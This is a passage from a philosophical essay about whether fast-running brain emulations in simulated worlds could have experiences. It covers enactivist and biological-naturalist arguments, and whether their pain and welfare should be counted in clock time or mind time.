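O'Regan's version of the sensorimotor theory is the most favourable to the emulation. O'Regan (2010) separates two questions about building a conscious robot. The first is about access consciousness, roughly the ability to use what you sense in deciding and acting. O'Regan thinks we can at least envisage building this, because it is a cognitive capacity. The second is about "raw feel", such as the redness of red, which looks harder to build because nobody can say quite what it is. O'Regan therefore says a theory of feel has to explain why feels differ from one another, why their differences have a structure (orange is closer to red than to green), and why sensory feels have a presence that thoughts lack.

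O'Regan argues, as in his work with Noë, that sensory experiences differ because we interact with things in different ways. That is why red doesn't sound like a bell, an example O'Regan and Erickson-Davis discuss in an interview. Presence comes partly from what O'Regan calls bodiliness: when you move, what you see changes, but what you are remembering doesn't. It also comes from grabbiness, which means that sudden changes in sensory input can seize your attention. A bang makes you turn round, whereas a fact can slip from your memory without your noticing.

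The emulation in the matched kitchen has both, so on this account it should feel the cup as present. In an unmatched world it would have less of each. A half-second turn of the head would take eight minutes of mind time, and hardly anything would be sudden. A lamp that reaches full brightness in 20 milliseconds would take 20 seconds of mind time, and probably wouldn't grab its attention. O'Regan's theory therefore seems to imply that acceleration alone would make the world feel less present, and that matching the world's speed to the mind's would reverse this.

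But the virtual world has to preserve the contingencies, which is demanding. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues ask how similar a simulated human must be to a real one before researchers can learn about people by studying it. They list five things that have to correspond: control structure, environment, personal and evolutionary history, social setting and institutions. They doubt anyone will manage this in the foreseeable future.

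An emulation would inherit its control structure and history from its original, but somebody would still have to build the environment. Today's simulators concentrate on vision, while human skin alone has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching. Kugele and colleagues' standard concerns research methods, so a world that falls short of it might still support experience. By O'Regan's theory, though, an emulation in a kitchen simulated only visually would see a cup but feel nothing when it picked it up.

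### Is there a cup to reach for?

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that a virtual cup is a real digital object, a pattern of data in a computer. The pattern exists whether or not anyone is looking at the cup. When the virtual hand pushes the cup, its stored position changes, and this changes what the emulation sees next. On this view, a mind that interacts with the cup is interacting with a real object rather than an illusion, even though the cup isn't made of china and can't hold real tea.

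A program can store the whole shape of a simulated cup in advance, so the cup, unlike a dreamed one, can have a back before anyone turns it round. A program that invented each new view as the emulation turned its head would be closer to a dream.

Chalmers accepts that a virtual kitten isn't a kitten, but says a virtual calculator really calculates. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a contributor uses the calculator example against the common remark that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. An emulated games console also lets you play the game. The difficulty is deciding whether experience is more like calculation, which a simulation can perform, or more like rain, which it can only represent.

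Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, replies that a simulation of a process is sure to be a real instance of it only if computation is enough for that process. Computation is enough for addition but not for rain, and whether it is enough for consciousness is the point in dispute. The answer that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it assumes that a simulated person can feel. Seth is right about this. If Chalmers's virtual realism is also right, the emulation has real digital objects to interact with, but showing that it has experiences takes a further argument.

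Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs. The person behaves as before, and he argues that it would be odd if experience faded while the person went on describing it. Seth, drawing on the philosopher Rosa Cao, answers that silicon parts probably couldn't match neurons so exactly. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some of a neuron's signals may also protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which would tie its signalling to its metabolism. These are good reasons to doubt that silicon neurons would work in a living head, but they are weaker against an emulation that also models the gas and the harmful chemicals.

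### Building the vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat, stimulated by a computer so that it seems to live an ordinary life. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Thompson and Cosmelli ask what engineers would have to build to achieve this. They conclude that the brain would need a physical body, not a virtual one.

The vat first has to keep the brain alive. It needs fluid to cushion the brain and carry off waste, and circulation to deliver oxygen and glucose. The supply has to vary by region and from moment to moment, because active regions need more blood. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010), an earlier version of the argument, describes how the brain manages its own glucose. Active tissue takes up more from the blood nearby, and the brain can also trigger the release of cortisol and adrenaline, which raise glucose levels throughout the bloodstream.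 A vat would need counterparts for all of this.

The brain's needs at any moment depend on activity it generates itself, so nobody can run the vat from outside on a fixed schedule. The brain and the vat have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.

The vat must also supply the senses. A machine would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements that the brain commands. Preparing the input in advance is hopeless, because there are too many possibilities. If the eyes jump 2.5 times a second and each jump can land in any of 100 places, ten seconds allow 25 jumps and

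100²⁵ = 10⁵⁰

different sequences. Thompson and Cosmelli follow Dennett in thinking that even the fastest computer couldn't calculate the right input as it went along. The stimulation must also leave the life support undisturbed. They think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain "real (synthetic, not virtual)" sense organs and limbs that it can control.

By this stage the vat maintains itself, responds to the brain and acts in the world. Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body and propose as the default assumption that any adequate vat would be one. If so, the thought experiment undermines itself, because it was meant to remove the body and leave the brain working as before.

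Much of this doesn't carry over to an emulation, which has no tissue to feed. If blood flow and hormones affect how neurons fire, engineers have to model them, but simulated blood is enough. The computer needs electricity and cooling, and engineers can supply both without knowing what the emulation is thinking about. The modelled brain and body would still have to regulate each other inside the program.

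The case against virtual senses is weaker still. The figure of 10⁵⁰ is the number of sequences someone would have to store, but a program that computes each view on demand needs only the ones along the path the eyes actually take. A computer powerful enough to emulate a brain could probably simulate a kitchen as well. A slow computer couldn't keep up with a living brain, but it could supply an emulated one if the program advances the mind and the world in lockstep.

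An emulation may therefore need a surrogate body, but the argument gives no reason why that body can't be virtual. Thompson and Cosmelli even define a body by its functional organisation, as a self-sustaining system that controls its own sensorimotor coupling with the outside world, and they allow it to be made of different materials from ours. A virtual body controls its coupling with the virtual kitchen, but it sustains itself only in the sense that virtual lungs oxygenate virtual blood, while a power station keeps the program running. They would presumably reject it for that reason, since they hold that consciousness is a way for an organism to regulate its life. But the difficulties of building a vat don't establish that claim about living things.

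### What does the emulation have to lose?

The argument that life is required starts with robots. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue that a closed sensorimotor loop is necessary for anything to mean something to a machine, but not sufficient. Many robots already have such a loop, but, as Di Paolo put it, "something fundamental is still missing". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery falls to a level the manufacturer chose, but a flat battery matters only to the owner, not to the machine.

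Froese and Ziemke also require constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. A system has constitutive autonomy if its own processes continually produce and maintain it, as a living cell's do. It is adaptive if it regulates itself to avoid conditions that would destroy it.

Engineers could try to give the emulation something to lose. They might write a rule that deletes it if its virtual body goes a month without food, but this would be as arbitrary as the vacuum cleaner's battery level. If they instead modelled the body cell by cell, starvation would need no special rule, because virtual cells that ran out of fuel would stop repairing one another and the body would fail. Such a body would have the right organisation within the program, but its death would still be less final than ours if somebody had kept a backup.

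A thought experiment from online discussions of AI illustrates that even a simulated body doesn't maintain the computer it runs on. Someone lying in bed adjusts the blankets and the window to stay comfortable. Without the person's knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans the room and everyone in it and runs a perfect simulation of them. The simulated person goes on adjusting the simulated blankets, but now survives only as long as the alien computer doesn't overheat, which the blankets can't affect. On this argument, the person's concern about temperature is no longer about the temperature their survival depends on.

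One reply is that we could tell the simulated person about the computer and give them control of its cooling system. The argument's defenders accept that this could work, though they expect it to be difficult. Another reply is that simulated cold can still kill the simulated body, so the person does have something to worry about. This second reply seems enough where experience is concerned, since we feel cold even though our own survival also depends on many things we can't feel, such as a weak blood vessel in the brain. The argument is more convincing about self-preservation, because the simulated person can't look after the computer without knowing that it exists.

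Speed matters here because the computer stays in the ordinary world however fast the kitchen runs. Suppose its chips would overheat one minute after a pump failed. An emulation at *k* = 1 would have a minute to respond, and one at *k* = 1,000 would have nearly 17 hours of mind time. Unlike a human, it could also slow its mind and the kitchen together. If the heat is proportional to the speed, slowing both to *k* = 500 would halve the heat, and nothing inside the kitchen would seem to change. An enactivist might see the beginnings of adaptivity in an emulation that did this for itself, although the computer still wouldn't be rebuilding its own parts.

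### Could a living body keep up?

Seth thinks consciousness probably belongs only to living systems, though not necessarily to all of them. Like Thompson, he stresses that living things continually rebuild themselves. He thinks the brain's predictions serve above all to keep the body alive, and that this task extends down to single neurons. A physical robot could regulate its energy and temperature, but it wouldn't produce itself. Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, but if it is, a virtual body should be enough too. He allows that life might not require carbon, and says his case may be wrong.

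Replies to Seth differ over how much of this they accept. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the turn to biology but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can convincingly limit what a conscious system could be made of.

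Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different difficulty in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. If two systems both learn flexibly, represent themselves, cooperate with others and give up short-term gains for long-term goals, but only one is conscious, because of what it is made of, then consciousness plays no distinctive part in any of these abilities. That would be surprising, since we would expect consciousness to do something in a creature's psychology. The emulation and its human original would be such a pair. Defenders of the living body can accept this result, but it is a real weakness in their position.

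If experience does require a living body, we couldn't get a very fast mind by speeding one up, because chemical reactions have their own rates. Warming a living thing speeds up most of its reactions, typically by a factor *Q* of two or three for every 10 degrees. To make them *k* times faster, the temperature has to rise by

Δ*T* = 10 · ln *k* / ln *Q*.

For *k* = 1,000 this is 100 degrees if *Q* is 2, and 63 degrees if *Q* is 3. A human body would have to reach 137 or 100 degrees Celsius, and its proteins would lose their shape well below either temperature. Better enzymes wouldn't help everywhere, because the one that clears the signalling chemical acetylcholine from the gaps between neurons already works almost as fast as the molecules can drift into it.

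Oxygen would be another obstacle. It spreads from the smallest blood vessels into the tissue around them, and the distance *r* that it can cover before cells use it up follows

*r* ∝ √(*DC*/*M*),

where *D* measures how fast oxygen spreads, *C* is its concentration in the blood and *M* is the rate at which the tissue uses it. If *M* rises a thousandfold, *r* becomes about 32 times smaller. Most cells in the human brain lie within roughly 20 thousandths of a millimetre of a blood vessel. The accelerated brain would have to bring that down to about 0.6 thousandths, which is far less than the width of a neuron. It would also produce about 20 kilowatts of heat instead of 20 watts, enough to warm it by four degrees every second if nothing carried the heat away.

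If Seth is right, a mind with our chemistry might run a little faster than ours but not a thousand times faster. Simulated metabolism has no such limit, because the program speeds up the virtual reactions along with everything else. But on his view, an emulation with only simulated metabolism would not produce a mind even at *k* = 1, before any speed-up.

### A creature that lives by steps

The Game of Life gives a cleaner test of whether clock time matters. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together at every step. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one square diagonally.

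Randall Beer, who evolved the disc that catches circles, uses the glider as a toy model of a self-maintaining body in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. The "on" cells can produce the next shape only if the cells right beside them are off, so Beer counts those cells as part of the glider. He tried all 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, patterns that the 24 cells surrounding the glider can form. The glider alternates between two shapes, a wedge and a rocket, and 16,683,428 of the patterns destroy it whichever shape it is in. These patterns are bad for the glider, but on an otherwise empty grid they would be neither good nor bad for anything.

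The wedge survives 72,440 surrounding patterns for one step, but that doesn't guarantee it will last longer. When Beer let the surroundings develop by the game's own rules, on an otherwise empty grid, only 4,458 of these patterns left a glider after two steps and 2,241 after more than ten.

Di Paolo has objected that bare self-maintenance distinguishes only between survival and destruction, with no better or worse in between, and that adaptivity has to be added. Beer answers that a glider's viable states differ in what the glider can survive next. In the wedge state, for example, it can withstand more than three times as many patterns as in the rocket state. This lets an observer rank the states, but the glider does nothing to reach the better ones, so Di Paolo's objection seems to stand. Beer and Di Paolo have since worked together on the question in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*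 (2023), which uses the glider to illustrate three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic.

None of Beer's results depends on how many seconds a step takes, because the rule of the game, like the program for a virtual kitchen, refers only to steps. Beer's *Bittorio revisited* (2019) works out all the lives a glider could lead in very small grids, and each is an ordered sequence of states with no length in seconds. In Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), gliders on random grids of 100 by 100 cells are usually most common after about 60 steps, and most have gone by step 5,000. Those 5,000 steps take 83 minutes at one step a second and five seconds at a thousand steps a second. The gliders would meet the same ends at either speed, even if someone switched the computer off for a year between two steps.

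Relative timing does matter to the glider. Beer found a class of patterns that merely reorient a glider in its wedge form but destroy one in its rocket form. We could create a small unmatched world by letting a glider take one extra step while its surroundings stood still. The glider could then meet such a pattern as a rocket instead of a wedge and disintegrate.

The glider shows that self-maintenance, structural coupling, and being good or bad for a system can all be defined without clock time. It doesn't prove that clock time is irrelevant to experience, since nobody supposes that a glider has experiences. An enactivist who thinks the emulation lacks something has to point to something other than clock time, and the obvious candidate is matter. Beer notes that for Maturana and Varela, a living system is an autopoietic system in the physical world. A glider isn't alive by that standard,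 even if it is autopoietic.

Seth offers another candidate. Digital computation depends only on the order of its steps, whereas a brain may depend on fine timing, electric fields and other continuous processes. If experience needs these, a digital emulation would have no experience at any speed. An analogue chip such as BrainScaleS-2 does have continuous dynamics, which run a thousand times faster than a brain's. Whether they would be enough depends on whether the timing must match a brain's in absolute terms or only in proportion. Proportion seems more likely, because the effect of a millisecond on a neuron depends mainly on how long its membrane and its neighbours take to respond.

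The table sets out what each requirement implies for the emulation in its kitchen, and what speed adds.

| What experience might require | At *k* = 1 | What changes at *k* = 1,000 in a matched world |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sensorimotor contingencies, which the mind can use | Met, if the kitchen is detailed enough | Nothing |
| A self-regulating body of any material | Met, if a virtual body counts | Nothing |
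| Living matter that maintains itself | Not met | Still not met, and our kind of living matter couldn't run this fast |
| Continuous physical processes | Not met on a digital computer | Nothing, unless their length in seconds matters |
| Concern for what really keeps the mind going | Not met, unless the mind knows about the computer | The computer's faults develop 1,000 times more slowly in mind time |

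Nearly all of these disagreements would also arise over an emulation that ran at our own pace. Someone who accepted that it had experiences at *k* = 1 but denied them at *k* = 1,000 would have to hold that the number of seconds a process takes matters in itself. They would also have to say at what speed the experiences stop. Questioning the emulation wouldn't help, because in its matched kitchen it would give the same answers at any speed.

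## How would the answer change the welfare of a fast mind?

How long an experience lasts might also affect how much good or harm it does. If an emulation at *k* = 1,000 has a headache for an hour of clock time, the headache lasts 1,000 hours of mind time, or nearly six weeks. If we count that as six weeks of pain, fast minds can suffer or benefit far more than we can in the same hour of clock time, but if we count it as an hour, they can suffer or benefit about as much as we can.

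In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect digital minds to think thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than we do, since computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. They argue that if such a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, the well-being it gains from a longer life should be measured in subjective years. It could buy more of them by paying for faster hardware, and at modest speeds the gain would be nearly proportional to the cost. Speed is one of several ways in which they think a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that turns resources into well-being much more efficiently than any human. Most of the 67 researchers and forecasters surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for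 welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation sentenced to four years in prison for a crime. At *k* = 1,000, four years of clock time would be 4,000 years of mind time, while four years of mind time would be over in a day and a half. They also ask whether a fast mind's pain is more urgent to relieve than a human's, because the fast mind experiences more of it during each second of delay. They state the principle that subjective duration is what counts, but say they don't argue for it. Subjective duration here is roughly mind time. They distinguish it from a person's impression of how fast time is passing, which a stimulant can distort without speeding up the neurons.

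### Does time drag for a fast mind?

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues against measuring welfare by felt duration. He starts by asking what felt duration is. It can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, since someone who has six minutes of pain is no better off for believing it was five. A difference in felt duration has to involve a difference in the experience itself.

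The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips offer a theory of why time seems to slow down in accidents. In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) considers a climber who falls for one second and reports that the fall seemed to last much longer. The experience can't have lasted, say, ten seconds, because the climber may have lost consciousness on landing. Phillips proposes that we perceive how long events last partly by comparing them with our own stream of thoughts, memories and images. When the stream speeds up, the world seems to slow down. Accident survivors often report both. Among those who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent told the researchers Noyes and Kletti that time had passed abnormally, nearly always slowly, and 68 per cent said their thoughts had speeded up.

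Others doubt that thought is responsible. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, dropped people 31 metres into a net. The fallers judged that their own fall had lasted 36 per cent longer than other people's, but a hand-held test showed no improvement in how finely they could see events in time. This result is compatible with Phillips's theory, which requires only thought to speed up. Stetson's team suspected that memory stretches the event afterwards. *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* describes another explanation, that strong bodily arousal disturbs a brain region that also helps with timing. If arousal is the cause, a calm accelerated mind might not find the world slow.

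On Arstila and Phillips's theory, time should seem to drag badly for a fast mind in a world that hasn't sped up to match, because far more thought than usual accompanies every event. This should last at least until the mind gets used to it. If events sped up along with its thoughts, the mind would notice no change.

Mogensen mentions the philosopher Simon Prosser's enactivist alternative, on which the felt speed of time depends on what we perceive ourselves as able to do in a given interval. This seems to imply that time would drag much less for an accelerated mind with ordinary arms. It might catch a falling cup, but it couldn't do a thousand things with its hands before the cup landed.

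Mogensen argues that even if time does drag for a fast mind, this doesn't make a pain worse in itself. If you learned only that your thoughts and memories ran faster than usual during a headache, relative to outside events, you would have no reason to think the headache had been worse. We care about "felt duration" because we don't know quite what it is. Once we accept a theory on which it is the relative speed of thought, it stops seeming important.

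Mogensen allows that faster thought could make pain more intense, for example by giving us more time to dwell on it. This could matter a lot in an unmatched world. If someone took five minutes to fetch a painkiller, an emulation at *k* = 1,000 would wait three and a half days of mind time, with almost nothing happening to distract it.

Another argument for felt duration compares it with intensity. The stove's temperature matters only because it affects how much a burn hurts. Similarly, perhaps we should judge a pain's duration by how long it feels rather than by the clock. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, Mogensen replies that the stove's temperature corresponds to how long your hand touched the stove. He thinks we should count how long the burning sensation lasts, which we can measure in clock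 time.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis written partly in reply to Mogensen, objects that when we imagine faster thought, we picture a racing mind rather than the whole mind running faster, including whatever does the perceiving. This is a good objection in the case of emulations. The accident survivors' thoughts sped up more than their perception did, but an emulation's pain processing speeds up with everything else, so Mogensen's conclusion about racing thoughts may not apply to it.

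The thesis proposes to measure welfare by

∫ *E*(*t*) · *T*′(*t*) *dt*,

where *E*(*t*) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time *t*, and *T*′(*t*) is how fast the subject's own mental processing runs at that time. For an ordinary person *T*′ is 1 and the formula gives clock time. For an accelerated mind *T*′ is *k*, so a constant pain counts *k* times as much per hour. The thesis justifies this by saying that welfare has to be good or bad for someone, so we should ask how much of the person it happens to. It also reports Mogensen's reply that we may be our feelings rather than our thoughts. In that case the speed of thought doesn't tell us how much of a person the pain is happening to.

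### Bursts of pain

On a different theory of felt duration, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Mogensen finds one possible reason why more frames would make a pain worse. Pain may come in short bursts, separated by moments of unconsciousness too brief to notice. If the bursts came more often without getting shorter, pain would fill more of each hour.

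This has a ceiling. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing the gaps completely makes the pain worse by a factor of

1 + *y*/*x*.

If the gaps are as long as the bursts, the factor is 2. For acceleration to make pain a thousand times worse in this way, the bursts would have to fill at most a thousandth of ordinary waking life. Mogensen adds that the argument supports measuring pain by clock time, because the harm comes from more clock time with pain in it. If speeding up a mind shortened the bursts as much as the gaps, there would be no extra pain.

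Digital computers may be an exception. A reader of Mogensen's summary points out that raising a chip's clock speed doesn't make signals cross the chip any faster. It only shortens the wait between steps, which the reader compares to a period of unconsciousness. Suppose that an emulation needs a thousand steps for each second of mind time, and that each step takes a ten-millionth of a second of actual work. At *k* = 1, the computer is working for 0.01 per cent of the time. At *k* = 1,000 it is working for 10 per cent, so if pain occurs only during the work, there is a thousand times as much pain even when measured in clock time. This increase stops at *k* = 10,000, when there are no waits left to shorten. But on the same assumption, an emulation at human speed would feel only about a third of a second of pain in an hour, which is hard to believe. An analogue chip has no waits between steps,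 so speeding it up would not add any pain in clock time.

Frames might also matter because a faster mind can feel changes that a slower one blurs together. Some philosophers think the badness of pain rises more steeply than its intensity. If badness is the square of intensity, a pain that flickers evenly between 0 and 2 has an average badness of 2, while a steady pain of 1 has a badness of only 1. A mind too slow to follow the flicker might feel only the average, a steady pain of 1. An accelerated mind receiving signals from an ordinary body would then suffer more than we do from the same injury. In a matched world the flicker would speed up too, so the accelerated mind would blur it as we do. Mogensen calls the idea that slower minds feel the average pure conjecture, and the idea gives no reason to think a constant pain would be worse for a faster mind.

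### Simone's copies

A thought experiment about simulation persuades many people that clock time can't be the measure. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system from her birth, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate that activity on a computer several times, at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour, and another takes decades. If Simone lived to 80, a one-hour run has a *k* of about 700,000.

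Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that the simulations are conscious, but sees no good reason to think that copies run at different speeds have equally good lives. The argument for equality is that every copy has the same experiences in the same order and none can tell how fast it is running, so their lives seem equally good as far as welfare depends on how a life feels. Mogensen accepts that if the lives were equally good, clock time couldn't be what matters, because the lives differ enormously in clock time.

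One reason might be that the copies' experiences are indistinguishable to those who have them. Mogensen asks which moments we should compare. Half an hour into the one-hour run, the copy is 40 years old, while half an hour into the slowest run, the copy is a newborn, so their experiences at the same clock time are easy to tell apart. Their experiences match if we compare the copies at the same age in mind time, but that comparison assumes that mind time is the right measure.

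Mogensen argues that two experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally bad, if "indistinguishable" means that there is some way of pairing up their moments so that the subject can't tell the members of any pair apart. In his example, a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain, once for one second and once for two. Each moment *t* of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2*t* of the longer one. The subject can't tell the members of any pair apart, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

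This is a convincing answer to the argument from indistinguishability, but it doesn't favour clock time. The mind in the example runs at the same speed on both occasions, so the longer pain is also twice as long in mind time, and Shulman and Bostrom would agree that it is worse. If the longer pain were instead the one-second pain run at half speed, it would be much less obvious that it was worse.

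The other reason for thinking the lives equally good is that every run carries out the same computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, specifies the order of its states but not how long each lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, its speed shouldn't affect how its life goes. Mogensen replies that leaving out duration is a known weakness of the model and shouldn't be taken as a discovery about minds. Critics such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected in the 1990s that cognition happens in real time, so a model without time leaves something out. Defenders of computational theories generally answer that we can add facts about how long each operation takes. Experience also unfolds in time, so an account of it that omits time is presumably incomplete.

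That seems right, but it leaves open which features of time to add. A model could include time but give weight only to proportions, such as the share of a life that each state takes up, which stay the same when mind and world speed up together. To defend clock time, Mogensen must also claim that an experience's length in seconds matters in itself.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* makes a related argument about a brain that runs at double speed. Such a brain processes the same quantity of a hormone in half the time, and nobody would say that it had processed half as much. Measuring experience by the clock is like photographing the brain at regular intervals and adding up the hormone in all the pictures, which would make the slower brain's total larger. Mogensen could reply that pain is more like a lamp, which gives more light the longer it stays on. The disagreement over Simone depends largely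 on which comparison is better, and neither side has shown which one is.

### A life at double speed

Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, shows that the natural assumptions on both sides can't all be true. In his example, Alice lives for one hour and feels the same pleasure throughout. Bob lives for two hours, and his second hour repeats the first. Chuck has Bob's whole stream of experience at double speed, so he lives for one hour, like Alice.

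If lives with the same inner stream are equally pleasant whatever their speed, Chuck's life is as pleasant as Bob's. If two people who live through the same hour and feel the same at every moment of it have equally pleasant lives, Chuck's life is also as pleasant as Alice's. Together, these principles imply that Alice's life is as pleasant as Bob's. But Bob has Alice's pleasant hour twice, which is surely better than having it once.

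Pruss concludes that pleasure must come in a finite number of pieces rather than continuously. Chuck would then have twice as many pieces in his hour as Alice, and his pleasure presumably wouldn't match hers at every moment. Mogensen would have to say instead that Chuck does worse than Bob because Chuck's pleasure ends sooner. Shulman and Bostrom would have to say that Chuck does better than Alice, although no moment of his hour is more pleasant than hers.

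Mogensen objects to using pieces of experience as the unit. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, even if our experience comes in pieces. If we counted each uninterrupted stretch of that mind's experience as one piece, eight hours of its pain would be no worse than one second of it.

A reader of Pruss's post doubts that Chuck could have Bob's experiences if they depend on interacting with the world. The reader points out that a record played at the wrong speed sounds quite different, and suggests that Chuck might have to be dreaming or meditating to have them.

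### What an enactivist could add

An enactivist could raise the same doubt about Simone, though this is an inference from the theories, since Mogensen and his opponents don't discuss it. The case assumes that the same neural processing gives the same experience, whether or not anything responds to it. Block and Noë disagree about whether that is true. Simone spent her life reaching for things and talking to people, while her copies only replay the resulting neural activity. If perceiving requires live interaction, the copies don't perceive anything, however fast they run. In that case, the copies may all fare equally well, but there is no reason to think any of them fares as well as Simone.

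We could repair the case by also simulating Simone's body and surroundings at the same speed as her brain. Each copy would then act on a world that responded, and an enactivist who accepts virtual bodies would have no further objection. We would again have to choose between clock time and mind time.

Requiring interaction for experience can affect whether there is any experience to count, but it doesn't determine how to count it. An enactivist might propose a different unit, such as the amount of interaction a mind completes. In an unmatched world, an accelerated mind's body can do roughly as much in an hour as ours can, while in a matched world at *k* = 1,000 it can do about a thousand times as much.

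### An hour of mild pain

Suppose an emulation at *k* = 1,000 feels a mild pain of constant intensity for one hour of clock time, and an ordinary person's hour of the same pain counts as 1. The table shows what the emulation's hour counts as on different views. The two rows that require coupling assume that the world must respond at a pace that suits the mind.

| How we count the pain | Unmatched world | Matched world |
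|---|---|---|
| By clock time | 1 | 1 |
| By mind time | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By clock time, if experience requires coupling | 0 | 1 |
| By mind time, if experience requires coupling | 0 | 1,000 |
| By the amount of interaction completed | About 1 | About 1,000 |

The zeros are hard to accept for pain, because people can feel pain while paralysed or in a limb they have lost. A more plausible view would require coupling only for perceiving the world, and would count the pain as in the first two rows.

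If so, an unmatched world could be a bad place for a fast mind. The pain would continue without input from the surroundings, but much of what makes life good depends on them. Shulman and Bostrom mention friendship and achievement among the goods that digital minds might enjoy to a superhuman degree. An emulation whose friends all ran at human speed would get little friendship. Counted by mind time, its suffering could be a thousand times ours without many of its pleasures increasing by as much.

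Counting welfare by clock time has a consequence that is just as hard to accept. An engineer who had to put an emulation through a painful hour could run it at *k* = 1,000 and finish in 3.6 seconds. In a matched world, the emulation wouldn't notice the change. It would remember the same hour and complain just as bitterly, but by the clock it would have suffered a thousandth as much. The engineer could also run its happiest hour at a thousandth of human speed, stretching it over nearly six weeks. The emulation wouldn't notice that either, but by the clock it would have a thousand times as much happiness. If the cost of computing is proportional to speed, this would cost no more than running the hour normally.

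Someone who is unsure which measure is right still has to decide how much a fast mind's pain should count. Mogensen gives a tentative probability of 10 to 30 per cent that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Suppose that we give mind time a 20 per cent chance of being the right measure for our emulation, and clock time 80 per cent. If we fix the human's hour of pain at 1, the emulation's hour has an expected badness of

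0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8.

If we fix the badness of the emulation's hour at 1 instead, the human's hour has an expected badness of 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8, which makes the emulation's pain only 1.25 times as important. Fixing the value of the human's hour seems more reasonable, because we know what an hour of mild pain is like for a human. But then even someone who thinks clock time is probably the right measure should give the emulation's pain about 200 times the weight of ours.
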